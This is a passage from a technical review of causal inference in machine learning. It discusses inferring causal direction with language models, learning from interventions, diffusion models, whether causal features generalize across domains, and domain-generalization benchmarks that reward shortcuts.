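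None of these tests directly addresses the three senses. The classifier comes closest to the second because it examines internal activity, but it shows only that the direction can be read from that activity. The network may still have no separate part for gravity or for an explosion. Someone who understands a mechanism perfectly could also fail the test. Without air resistance, a thrown ball follows the same law of motion forwards and backwards in time, so a clip that shows only its flight has no detectable direction. Conversely, a model could pass by learning that people usually walk facing forwards, without learning what would happen if someone intervened.

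### Scoring two sequences of events

A network operator may have one log of alarms from each of two machines and want to know which machine's faults caused the other's. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, proposed a way to infer this from a single pair of logs. They score the hypothesis "X causes Y" by

S(X→Y) = −log P(X) − log P(Y | X),

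do the same with X and Y exchanged, and choose the direction with the lower score. A pretrained language model supplies the probabilities. The procedure is as follows:

1. Replace each type of event with a random letter or digit.
2. Write each sequence twice in a row, which makes its patterns easier for the model to pick up.
3. Compute both scores.
4. Repeat with 1,111 random replacements and average, so that the model's associations with particular symbols cancel out.

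In the synthetic tests, one random machine generated X and a second converted it into Y. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, the method inferred the right direction for 91.9% of pairs, averaged over four length ranges. Accuracy was 78.9% for the shortest sequences and at least 96% for those with 128 symbols or more. Writing each sequence only once lowered the average to 74.8%, and without the random replacement, accuracy was between 49% and 62%. When asked directly which sequence caused the other, Llama models were right about 50% of the time, even with 70 billion parameters.

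The real data were measurements, such as processor load and network traffic, from four computer systems. Prasad and colleagues converted these measurements into events by recording each change between low, medium and high.

| System | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Storm ingestion (processing of incoming messages) | 9 | 61.1% |
| Antivirus activity | 16 | 78.1% |
| Message pipeline | 10 | 72.5% |
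| Web server | 14 | 69.6% |

Together, about 35 of the 49 pairs were correct. (The paper's text gives slightly different accuracies, which also give a total of 35.) Someone guessing on 49 independent pairs would do this well about once in 500 attempts, but many pairs within a system share a variable, so the evidence is weaker than that. Three standard methods for time series, including Granger causality, scored between 34% and 57% on the same systems, although they had the full numerical data.

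The reason the method works is less clear. P(X) P(Y | X) and P(Y) P(X | Y) equal the same joint probability, so a model with the correct joint distribution would give both directions the same score. Prasad and colleagues define their probability differently, as the chance that one process causes the other, but the language model estimates only the probability of a text. The scores can differ because "X, then Y" and "Y, then X" are different texts, and the model predicts one better than the other.

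In the synthetic data, a simple machine computes Y from X, and the language model may learn this rule more easily than its inverse. If so, the method depends on effects being easier to compute from causes than the reverse. Any causal interpretation of a loss gap between forward and backward text models depends on the same assumption. The score is also harder to interpret because the sequences are written twice, so the model can predict much of the second copy by repeating the first.

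The method always returns a direction, even for unrelated sequences. That direction describes the machines, and the language model is only a tool for measuring it, as Stienstra's file compressor was. A correct answer is therefore not evidence that the language model has captured causal structure in any of the three senses.

Kıcıman and colleagues, cited by Prasad and colleagues, found that language models did better than earlier methods at choosing the causal direction when given the variables' names. Answers recalled from text can support correct predictions about interventions that people have already described, but they don't show that the model could infer the direction from measurements of two unfamiliar quantities.

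### Learning direction from interventions

Experiments can settle a causal direction that passive observations leave open, so a network trained on experimental data might be expected to learn causal direction. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested this on synthetic systems in which a hidden variable makes the observed correlation misleading. A simple case is X = Z + U and Y = X − 3Z, where Z is hidden and Z and U are independent with variance 1. In passive observations, Y falls by 0.5 on average for each one-unit increase in X. But raising X by one unit in an experiment raises Y by one.

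The network was a small transformer with 25.7 million parameters. Each input contained a few records from one system, followed by a question about the value of Y when someone sets X to a given value. In the first experiment all the records were passive observations, and Xun varied the share of training examples that came from interventions. As the share rose from 0 to 100%, the size of the predicted effect of X on Y grew from 0.169 to 0.384, but its sign was wrong throughout. The network had learned from the interventions that setting X has a sizeable effect, but it took the sign of that effect from the correlation in the records.

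When there is a hidden common cause, passive observations alone can't determine the right answer, so the network had to guess. Following the correlation was a reasonable guess, because the correlation had the right sign in most training questions.

The next experiment is more informative because some networks also received records of experiments on X. All three networks trained only on interventional examples. Xun tested each on the same 50 systems.

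| Records in the input | Right sign | Nearly flat | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four errors in the last row are about what noise in the records would produce. The network in the middle row gave the wrong sign in 19 systems even though its input included relevant experiments, and doubling the number of experimental records didn't help. When Xun erased the observations without retraining the network, it got the sign right in seven of nine systems. This suggests the network could use the experiments, but the observations prevented it from doing so.

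Further tests examined whether the observations' values mattered or only their presence. On 33 systems, the network got the sign right 16 times with four genuine observations, 21 times with observations from a different system, and 25 times when zeros replaced the values. So the values themselves lowered accuracy, and values from the same system lowered it most. A network 36 times the size still got the sign wrong in 14 of 44 systems with mixed records and in 3 of 50 with experiments only, although the effects it predicted were much smaller.

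The 41 correct signs are limited evidence that the network could infer the sign of an effect, because the true effect was positive in all 50 systems and in training. A network that always predicted a positive effect would have got every sign right. Xun found a tendency towards positive answers by testing the networks on textbook examples with effects of both signs. Where the true effect was negative, the network trained on experiments alone got the sign wrong in 24 of 27 cases. After retraining on effects of both signs, it learned to infer the sign from experiments in systems like those it had trained on, but it was still biased towards positive answers on the textbook examples.

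This experiment directly tests the third sense, answers to interventions. The result depends on what else is in the input, so a correct answer in one context doesn't guarantee a correct answer in another. The network doesn't answer well across all these interventions, as an agent of the kind in Richens and Everitt's theorem would have to.

### One part for each mechanism

Xun also looked for where in the network observations override experiments. Copying internal activity from a run with zeros into the observation positions in the early layers restored almost all of the correct effect. But copying a few selected components did not clearly work better than copying random ones, so no small part of the network appeared to be responsible.

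Ordinary training does not require a network to keep separate mechanisms in separate parts. In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) designed a training method that encourages this. They took half of a set of handwritten digits and changed each image in one of ten ways: shifting it in one of eight directions, inverting its contrast or adding noise. They gave the learner these altered images and the unaltered other half, without labelling the changes or providing matching pairs.

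The learner consisted of ten small networks, called experts, and a discriminator, a network that scores how much an image looks like an unaltered digit. Training repeats these steps:

1. Give an altered image to every expert.
2. Let the discriminator score their outputs.
3. Train only the expert with the highest score, so that it does even better on such images.
4. Train the discriminator to tell the experts' outputs from real unaltered digits.

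An expert that is slightly better at removing noise wins more noisy images, trains on them and improves further. In the experiments, the experts came to specialise in undoing different changes. They also worked on letters and symbols from the Omniglot collection, which they had not seen in training. One would expect this transfer if an expert has learned a change itself rather than which digits it was applied to.

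With too many experts, some never win an image or several share one change. With too few, one expert may handle several changes, or some changes may go unlearned. The match between experts and mechanisms therefore depends on having about the right number of experts, which isn't known in advance.

If a new kind of change appeared and a single expert won all the affected images, only that expert would need to adapt. The training rule guarantees much of this because it doesn't update losing experts. As with Scherrer and colleagues' networks, the designers built in the separate parts, so the result doesn't show that a single large network would develop them on its own.

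The experts trained by Parascandolo and colleagues also run the mechanisms backwards, each recovering the original image from the altered one. This is possible here because each image had undergone only one simple change, chosen at random.

### The two directions of a diffusion model

Diffusion models apply the same idea on a much larger scale. During training, noise gradually destroys the data, and a network learns to reverse the process. To generate something new, the network starts from noise and runs the reversal. Casado Noguerales, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?*, analyse the version for text and other discrete data, where the noise replaces tokens with random ones or with a blank called a mask. The noise consists of random jumps between states, and the exact reversal has the rate

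reverse rate from z to y = noising rate from y to z × q(y) / q(z),

where q(y) and q(z) are the probabilities of the two states in the partly noised data at that moment.

The designers choose the noising rate without looking at the data, but q depends on the data. Suppose each data point is the label "high" or "low" for a city, and the noise switches labels at a rate of 1 in each direction. The table gives the rates at the start of noising, when q still equals the original distribution.

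| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cities that are high | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Noising rate, either direction | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse rate, low to high | 1 | 0.25 |
| Reverse rate, high to low | 1 | 4 |

The same noising process has a different reversal in each country. Most cities in Country 2 are low, so the reversal there turns "high" into "low" at sixteen times the rate of the opposite change. As noise accumulates, the labels approach an even split and the reverse rates approach 1 in both countries.

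In ICM terms, the clean data are the cause, the noisy data are the effect, and the noising is the mechanism. Cause and mechanism share no information because the designers made them independent. The network learns to reverse the noising, so it predicts cause from effect, which is the anticausal direction. The reversal depends on both the noising and the distribution of the clean data, so the network must learn that distribution.

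A formula from Casado Noguerales and colleagues separates the two ingredients. The probability that a clean token had a certain value, given the whole noisy text, is proportional to

P(clean token | the other noisy tokens) × P(noisy token | clean token).

The second factor is the noise, which the designers already know, so the network has to learn only the first. Casado Noguerales and colleagues also prove that the lowest possible training loss equals the entropy of the data, whatever the kind of noise. So, as with forward and backward text models, a difference in loss between two kinds of noise must come from how well the networks learn, not from the data.

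This asymmetry is between data and noise, so it is unrelated to causal relations within the data. Suppose a masked diffusion model trains on the altitudes (a) and temperatures (t) of cities in Country 1. The noise sometimes hides one value and sometimes both, so the network has to learn P(a), P(t), P(t | a) and P(a | t). In Country 2, only P(t | a) would still be correct, but nothing in the training distinguishes it from the other three.

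## Do causal predictors hold up better under real shifts?

In the two-country example, we assumed that the mechanism from altitude to temperature was the same in both countries, but real environments may not share their mechanisms. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt used recorded data to compare predictors based on causes with predictors that use every available feature. They found no task in which the causal predictors were more accurate in new environments.

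### Sixteen tasks with data about people

The tasks include predicting who has diabetes, who receives food stamps, who votes and which patients die in hospital. Each data set has several environments, some of which serve only for testing. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner to sort the features into groups:

- A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
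- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, features that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it.
- An *anticausal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the target, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups and there are 25 features:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, former smoking, marital status |
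| Arguably causal (including the causal ones) | 17 | Obesity, current smoking, diet, exercise |
| Anticausal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease |
| Neither | 2 | – |

Health insurance is also in the anticausal group, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin therapy can lead to weight gain. The two intensive-care tasks have far more features, 7,491 each, of which Nastl and Hardt consider 1,445 arguably causal and only 5 causal.

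For each group of features, they trained ensembles of decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to withstand distribution shifts. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, they also trained five causal methods, including invariant risk minimization (IRM). They tried 50 settings for each method and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy in the training environments, since a developer would not normally have labelled data from new environments. They then measured accuracy on held-out data from the training environments and on data from the new ones.

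### All features did at least as well in every task

| Finding, within the margin of error | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features at least as accurate as causal features, in training and new environments | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features at least as accurate as causal features, in both | 16 of 16 |
| All features lose significantly less accuracy in new environments than causal features | 7 of 16 |
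| All features and arguably causal features lose about the same amount | 15 of 16 |
| Models with causal features give nearly everyone the most common answer | 7 of 16 |

The last row limits what we can conclude from the others. A model that predicts the same outcome for everyone loses accuracy only if that outcome becomes less common. In those seven tasks, the loss of accuracy therefore mostly measures a change in how common the outcome is, and is weak evidence about whether the mechanism is stable. Hospital mortality is the only task in which the model using causal features lost less accuracy than the one using all features, and there too the causal model predicted the majority outcome for everyone.

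The differences can also be very small. The plot for diabetes covers accuracies from about 87.2% to 87.8% in the training environments and from about 82.5% to 83.5% in the new ones. One of the predictors plotted makes the same prediction for everyone. Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, and reached the same conclusions.

Five tasks had anticausal features. Predictors using only these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new environments. But adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks, a result Nastl and Hardt call astounding.

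A feature can be useless alone but useful in combination with others. Suppose 12% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure affects 70% of them but only 30% of everyone else. A person with high blood pressure then has a 24% probability of diabetes, so the best guess from blood pressure alone is always "no diabetes". But if someone's other risk factors already imply a probability of 35%, high blood pressure raises it to 56%. In a group of such people, using blood pressure raises accuracy from 65% to 70%.

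The causal methods did not beat standard models trained on arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Algorithms that search for causes did no better. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of the six tasks Nastl and Hardt tried it on, and the PC algorithm, which uses patterns of conditional independence, did so in 4 of 14. PC classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

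### Objections to the comparison

Nastl and Hardt think their results are consistent with the theorems about worst-case error, because the theorems' assumptions, such as a complete set of direct causes and a constant mechanism, are unlikely to hold in such data. They note that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California.

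One objection is that the causal predictors lacked important causes. Four features cannot account for everything that leads to diabetes, and when some causes are missing, even a constant mechanism can look different in each environment. The arguably causal group probably covers more of the causes, but it also includes features that the target affects, so it isn't a clean test either.

Another possible explanation is that the shifts were too mild. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, as in the earlier worked example, causal features did best only after a strong shift.

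Readers may also dispute how Nastl and Hardt sorted the features. The researchers checked whether removing any single causal feature, or adding any single feature to the arguably causal ones, would change their conclusions. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none clearly beat the full set. But 25 features have about 34 million subsets, so 500 random ones would almost certainly miss the set of true causes.

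The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly. Every subset that beat the full set lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right, so these models did better in new environments when they left out one of the causes. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for this.

They do suggest one reason why using all features usually works. They argue that if every environment is a reweighted version of the others, the classifier with the fewest errors in one has the fewest errors in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if the weights also depend on the target. For example, a cold city in Country 1 has a 0.8 probability of being high, so the best guess is "high". In a country with the same atmosphere where only 10% of cities are high,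 that probability is 0.31, so the best guess is "low".

Another reason is that useless features do little harm when there is plenty of data. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 3,450 synthetic tasks without distribution shift. A target's *Markov boundary* consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model has these, no other feature adds information about the target. Restricting models to the true boundary reduced the median prediction error by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method, but by only 4% for XGBoost, a tree ensemble that already largely ignores useless features. Boundaries that algorithms inferred from data rarely gave better predictions than the full set of features.

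For linear regression with Gaussian data, Wan and colleagues give the expected extra error from estimating p coefficients from n examples as

σ²p / (n − p − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Going from 20 features to 100 therefore adds about 9% of σ² with 1,000 examples, but only 0.2% with 40,000. Leaving out a feature from the boundary causes an error that remains however many examples there are. A strict list of causes excludes the target's effects and probably some of its causes, so with large data sets it is at a disadvantage unless the shift is strong.

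### Shifts in a hidden common cause

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *When Shift Happens*. They suppose that a hidden variable affects both the features and the target, and that its distribution differs between environments. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. A change in that variable's distribution can alter P(x), P(y), P(x | y) and P(y | x) all at once, even if no mechanism changes.

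The paper illustrates this with simulated data in which Y rises with X within every environment, but environments with higher values of X have lower values of Y overall. A regression on the pooled data therefore estimated that Y falls as X rises, and IRM also got the direction wrong. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, to the regression recovered the correct relationship.

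To analyse what a predictor needs, they use the ordinary mutual information I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Φ be the features a model computes from its input, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ) + I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y)] − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term is the information the features contain about the target within an environment. The last is the information in the features that the prediction doesn't use. The four terms in brackets describe how the distributions differ between environments. One of them, I(Y; E | Φ), measures concept shift as the information the environment adds about the target once the features are known.

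Reddy and colleagues then argue that the bracket is zero if a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and one of X and Y causes the other. They conclude that a good predictor should learn the relationship within each environment instead of looking for a single rule that fits them all. But the bracket is not always zero under these conditions. Suppose half the data come from an environment where X and the hidden variable are always 1, the other half come from one where both are always 0, and Y is their product. X never varies within an environment, so the first term is zero. Yet X predicts Y perfectly across the pooled data, so if the model outputs X, I(Y; Ŷ) is one bit, all of which comes from half the bracket.

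Their evidence for hidden common causes in real data is also weak. They estimated all four kinds of shift in eight of Nastl and Hardt's data sets and took the presence of these shifts as a sign of hidden common causes. In seven of them, the estimated concept shift is about 2, which cannot be right because nothing can provide more than one bit of information about a yes-or-no target. Differences in income and eligibility rules between states would also produce all four kinds of shift, without any hidden common cause.

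### Extra features as stand-ins

The explanation of why extra features help holds whether or not the bracket is zero. If a feature reflects the hidden cause, a model can use it in place of that cause, even if the feature neither causes the target nor results from it.

For example, suppose a hidden variable H has variance 1 and its mean is 0 during training. Let

X = H + noise, Y = X + H + noise, W = H + noise,

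where the noise terms are independent, with variance 1 for X and Y and 0.25 for W. W has no effect on Y, and Y has none on W. The table shows mean squared errors.

| Predictor of Y | During training | Mean of H rises to 3 | W reads 3 too high, H unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (the true effect of X on Y) | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 1.5X (best linear predictor from X) | 1.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Best linear predictor from X and W | 1.17 | 1.42 | 5.17 |

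The predictor based on the true causal effect does worst when H changes, because it ignores H. The predictor that uses W does best, because W reveals most of the change. In the last column, however, the mechanism of W itself has changed, so relying on W makes the predictions worse.

Reddy and colleagues compared accuracy with the same groups of features that Nastl and Hardt used. These are the average accuracies in new environments:

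| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the loss of the worst-off group) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalises differences in loss between environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

XGBoost gained 7.1 points from using all features instead of only the causal ones, but adding just the arguably causal features gave 6.8 of those points. Three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with the full set. So most of the improvement came from using a longer list of causes, and the remaining features made little difference.

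The low scores for IRM and VREx are less informative because they are averages over five random choices of settings. IRM also reached only 71.2% accuracy in its training environments using all features, compared with 83.6% for the simple neural network, so its scores in new environments are not a fair test of the method.

### Benchmarks that reward shortcuts

*Domain generalization* means training a model on several environments so that it does well in new ones. The DomainBed benchmark compared 14 methods for this on seven image data sets, and ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most of the gains reported until then came from inconsistent evaluation.

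Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the benchmarks cannot show whether shortcuts matter in practice. In many of them, accuracy in new environments rises with accuracy in the training environments, as *Accuracy on the Line* found. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that this pattern disappears when those conditions hold.

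Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives the example of a model detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert only after diagnosing the condition. Suppose the appearance of the lungs gives the right answer in 75% of images at every hospital, while the tube does so in 90% of images at the training hospital. Models differ in how often they follow the tube instead of the lungs.

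| Images in which the model follows the tube | Accuracy, training hospital | Accuracy, new hospital where the tube is right 80% of the time | Accuracy, new hospital where the tube is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| All | 90% | 80% | 60% |

At the first new hospital, the tube is less reliable than before but still more reliable than the lungs. Models that are more accurate at the original hospital are therefore also more accurate at this one, and a benchmark based on the two would rank the model that ignores the tube last. That model would rank first only at a hospital where the tube is less reliable than the lungs. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) states this condition more generally, requiring that the non-causal correlations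 reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to noise.

When Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks, most still showed accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023) had similarly pointed out that DomainBed's data sets, apart from one with coloured digits, contain no explicit spurious correlations between environments and labels. In many of them, the environments differ in style instead, as with photographs and sketches of the same animals. The domains may also be too easy for large pretrained models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. It also found that CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, is accurate on them without further training, possibly because its training data included similar images.

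Average accuracy can also hide failures. At the new hospital in the table where the tube is right 80% of the time, it could be right for 90% of the images in one group and 60% in another, with the first group twice as large. Models that follow the tube do worse on the second group, but the overall accuracy doesn't show it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches test sets for such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, the method found coherent groups of images, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which models with higher accuracy in training environments had lower accuracy in the new ones.

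The pattern also depends on the choice of models and how they were trained. Suppose every model follows the tube in half of the images, and the models differ only in how well they read lungs. Their accuracy at the hospital where the tube is right only 60% of the time would still rise perfectly with their original accuracy, although each model would lose 15 points there. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that incorrect training labels can make the relationship between the two accuracies negative. In satellite images with such labels, it was negative when the networks fitted every label, but positive when training stopped early.

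Methods designed to ignore spurious correlations can fail even when those correlations are strong. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test environment. The specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

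### A recent gain and its baselines

Some recent papers report that causal methods do beat ordinary training. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, argue that earlier methods failed because each assumed a single causal structure. Their method considers three:

| Assumed structure | What the learned features Φ should satisfy |
|---|---|
| The target causes the input | Φ is independent of the environment, given the target |
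| The input causes the target, and a hidden variable affects the input | The target is independent of the environment, given Φ |
| Part of the input causes the target, the target causes another part, and a hidden variable affects both the target and that other part | Φ is independent of the environment |

IRM corresponds to the second row. During training, the new method measures how badly the current features violate each condition and adds a penalty based mostly on the smallest violation. On synthetic data with 5,000 examples, it identified the correct structure at least 95% of the time.

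On three DomainBed data sets, its average accuracy was 2.1 to 4.2 points higher than that of the best competing method. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Each row of the next table gives the results of testing on one style after training on the others. The last column comes from a different paper, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

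| Style left out | Ordinary training | IRM | New method | Ordinary training, other paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 93.2% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| Paintings | 66.0% | 66.2% | 68.5% | 86.2% |
| Cartoons | 51.8% | 51.7% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Sketches | 37.6% | 37.6% | 40.5% | 77.1% |
| Average | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% | 83.8% |

The new method's average is 19.5 points below the average reported for ordinary training in the other paper. Behnam and Wang froze a small pretrained network, ResNet18, and trained only the layers added on top of it, so that all methods started from the same features. This is reasonable for comparing training objectives, but it leaves open whether the gain survives when the whole network is trained. Their only reported comparison of that kind, with photographs held out for testing, gave 95.0% for the new method and 95.1% for ordinary training. They note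 that there was little room for improvement on photographs, so a similar test on sketches would be more informative.

They also chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy in the test environment, which a developer would not know. Ordinary training has no such penalty to tune. Nastl and Hardt chose all settings using the training environments.

Even a real gain on PACS would not show that the method had found causal structure. The method selected the first structure when paintings or sketches were left out and the second when photographs or cartoons were left out, but leaving out a style does not change how pictures and labels are related. Behnam and Wang acknowledge that none of the three conditions held exactly on any split, and describe the selected structure as only the closest match.

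Their experiment with coloured digits is a better test of reliance on a shortcut, because the shortcut reverses at test time. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agrees with the correct answer in 90% and 80% of the images in the two training environments, but in only 10% of the test images. The new method scored 45.2%, ordinary training 27.2% and IRM 21.3%. A model that used only colour would score about 10%, and random guessing would score 50%. So the new method relied on colour less than the others did, but scored slightly worse than random guessing.

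### What a result under shift implies

A high score in new environments is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on causes. At the hospital where predictions based on the tube were correct 80% of the time, the most accurate model used no information from the lungs. A high score would be stronger evidence if the benchmark's designers showed that a model using the suspected shortcut would fail the benchmark.

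A model that relies on non-causes won't necessarily fail either. Using the effects of diabetes as features improved predictions in new groups of people, and W was the most useful feature when the hidden cause changed. Predicting a failure requires knowing which mechanisms are likely to change where the model will be used, and how much the model depends on them.

Natural changes can provide such tests, and Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for data from before and after events such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt name two medical tasks where earlier research suggests causal methods could help. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals. The other is predicting deaths in a hospital that has replaced its clinical information system. A new system changes how staff record a patient's condition but not what patients die of, so a model that relies on the old recording habits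 should lose accuracy.
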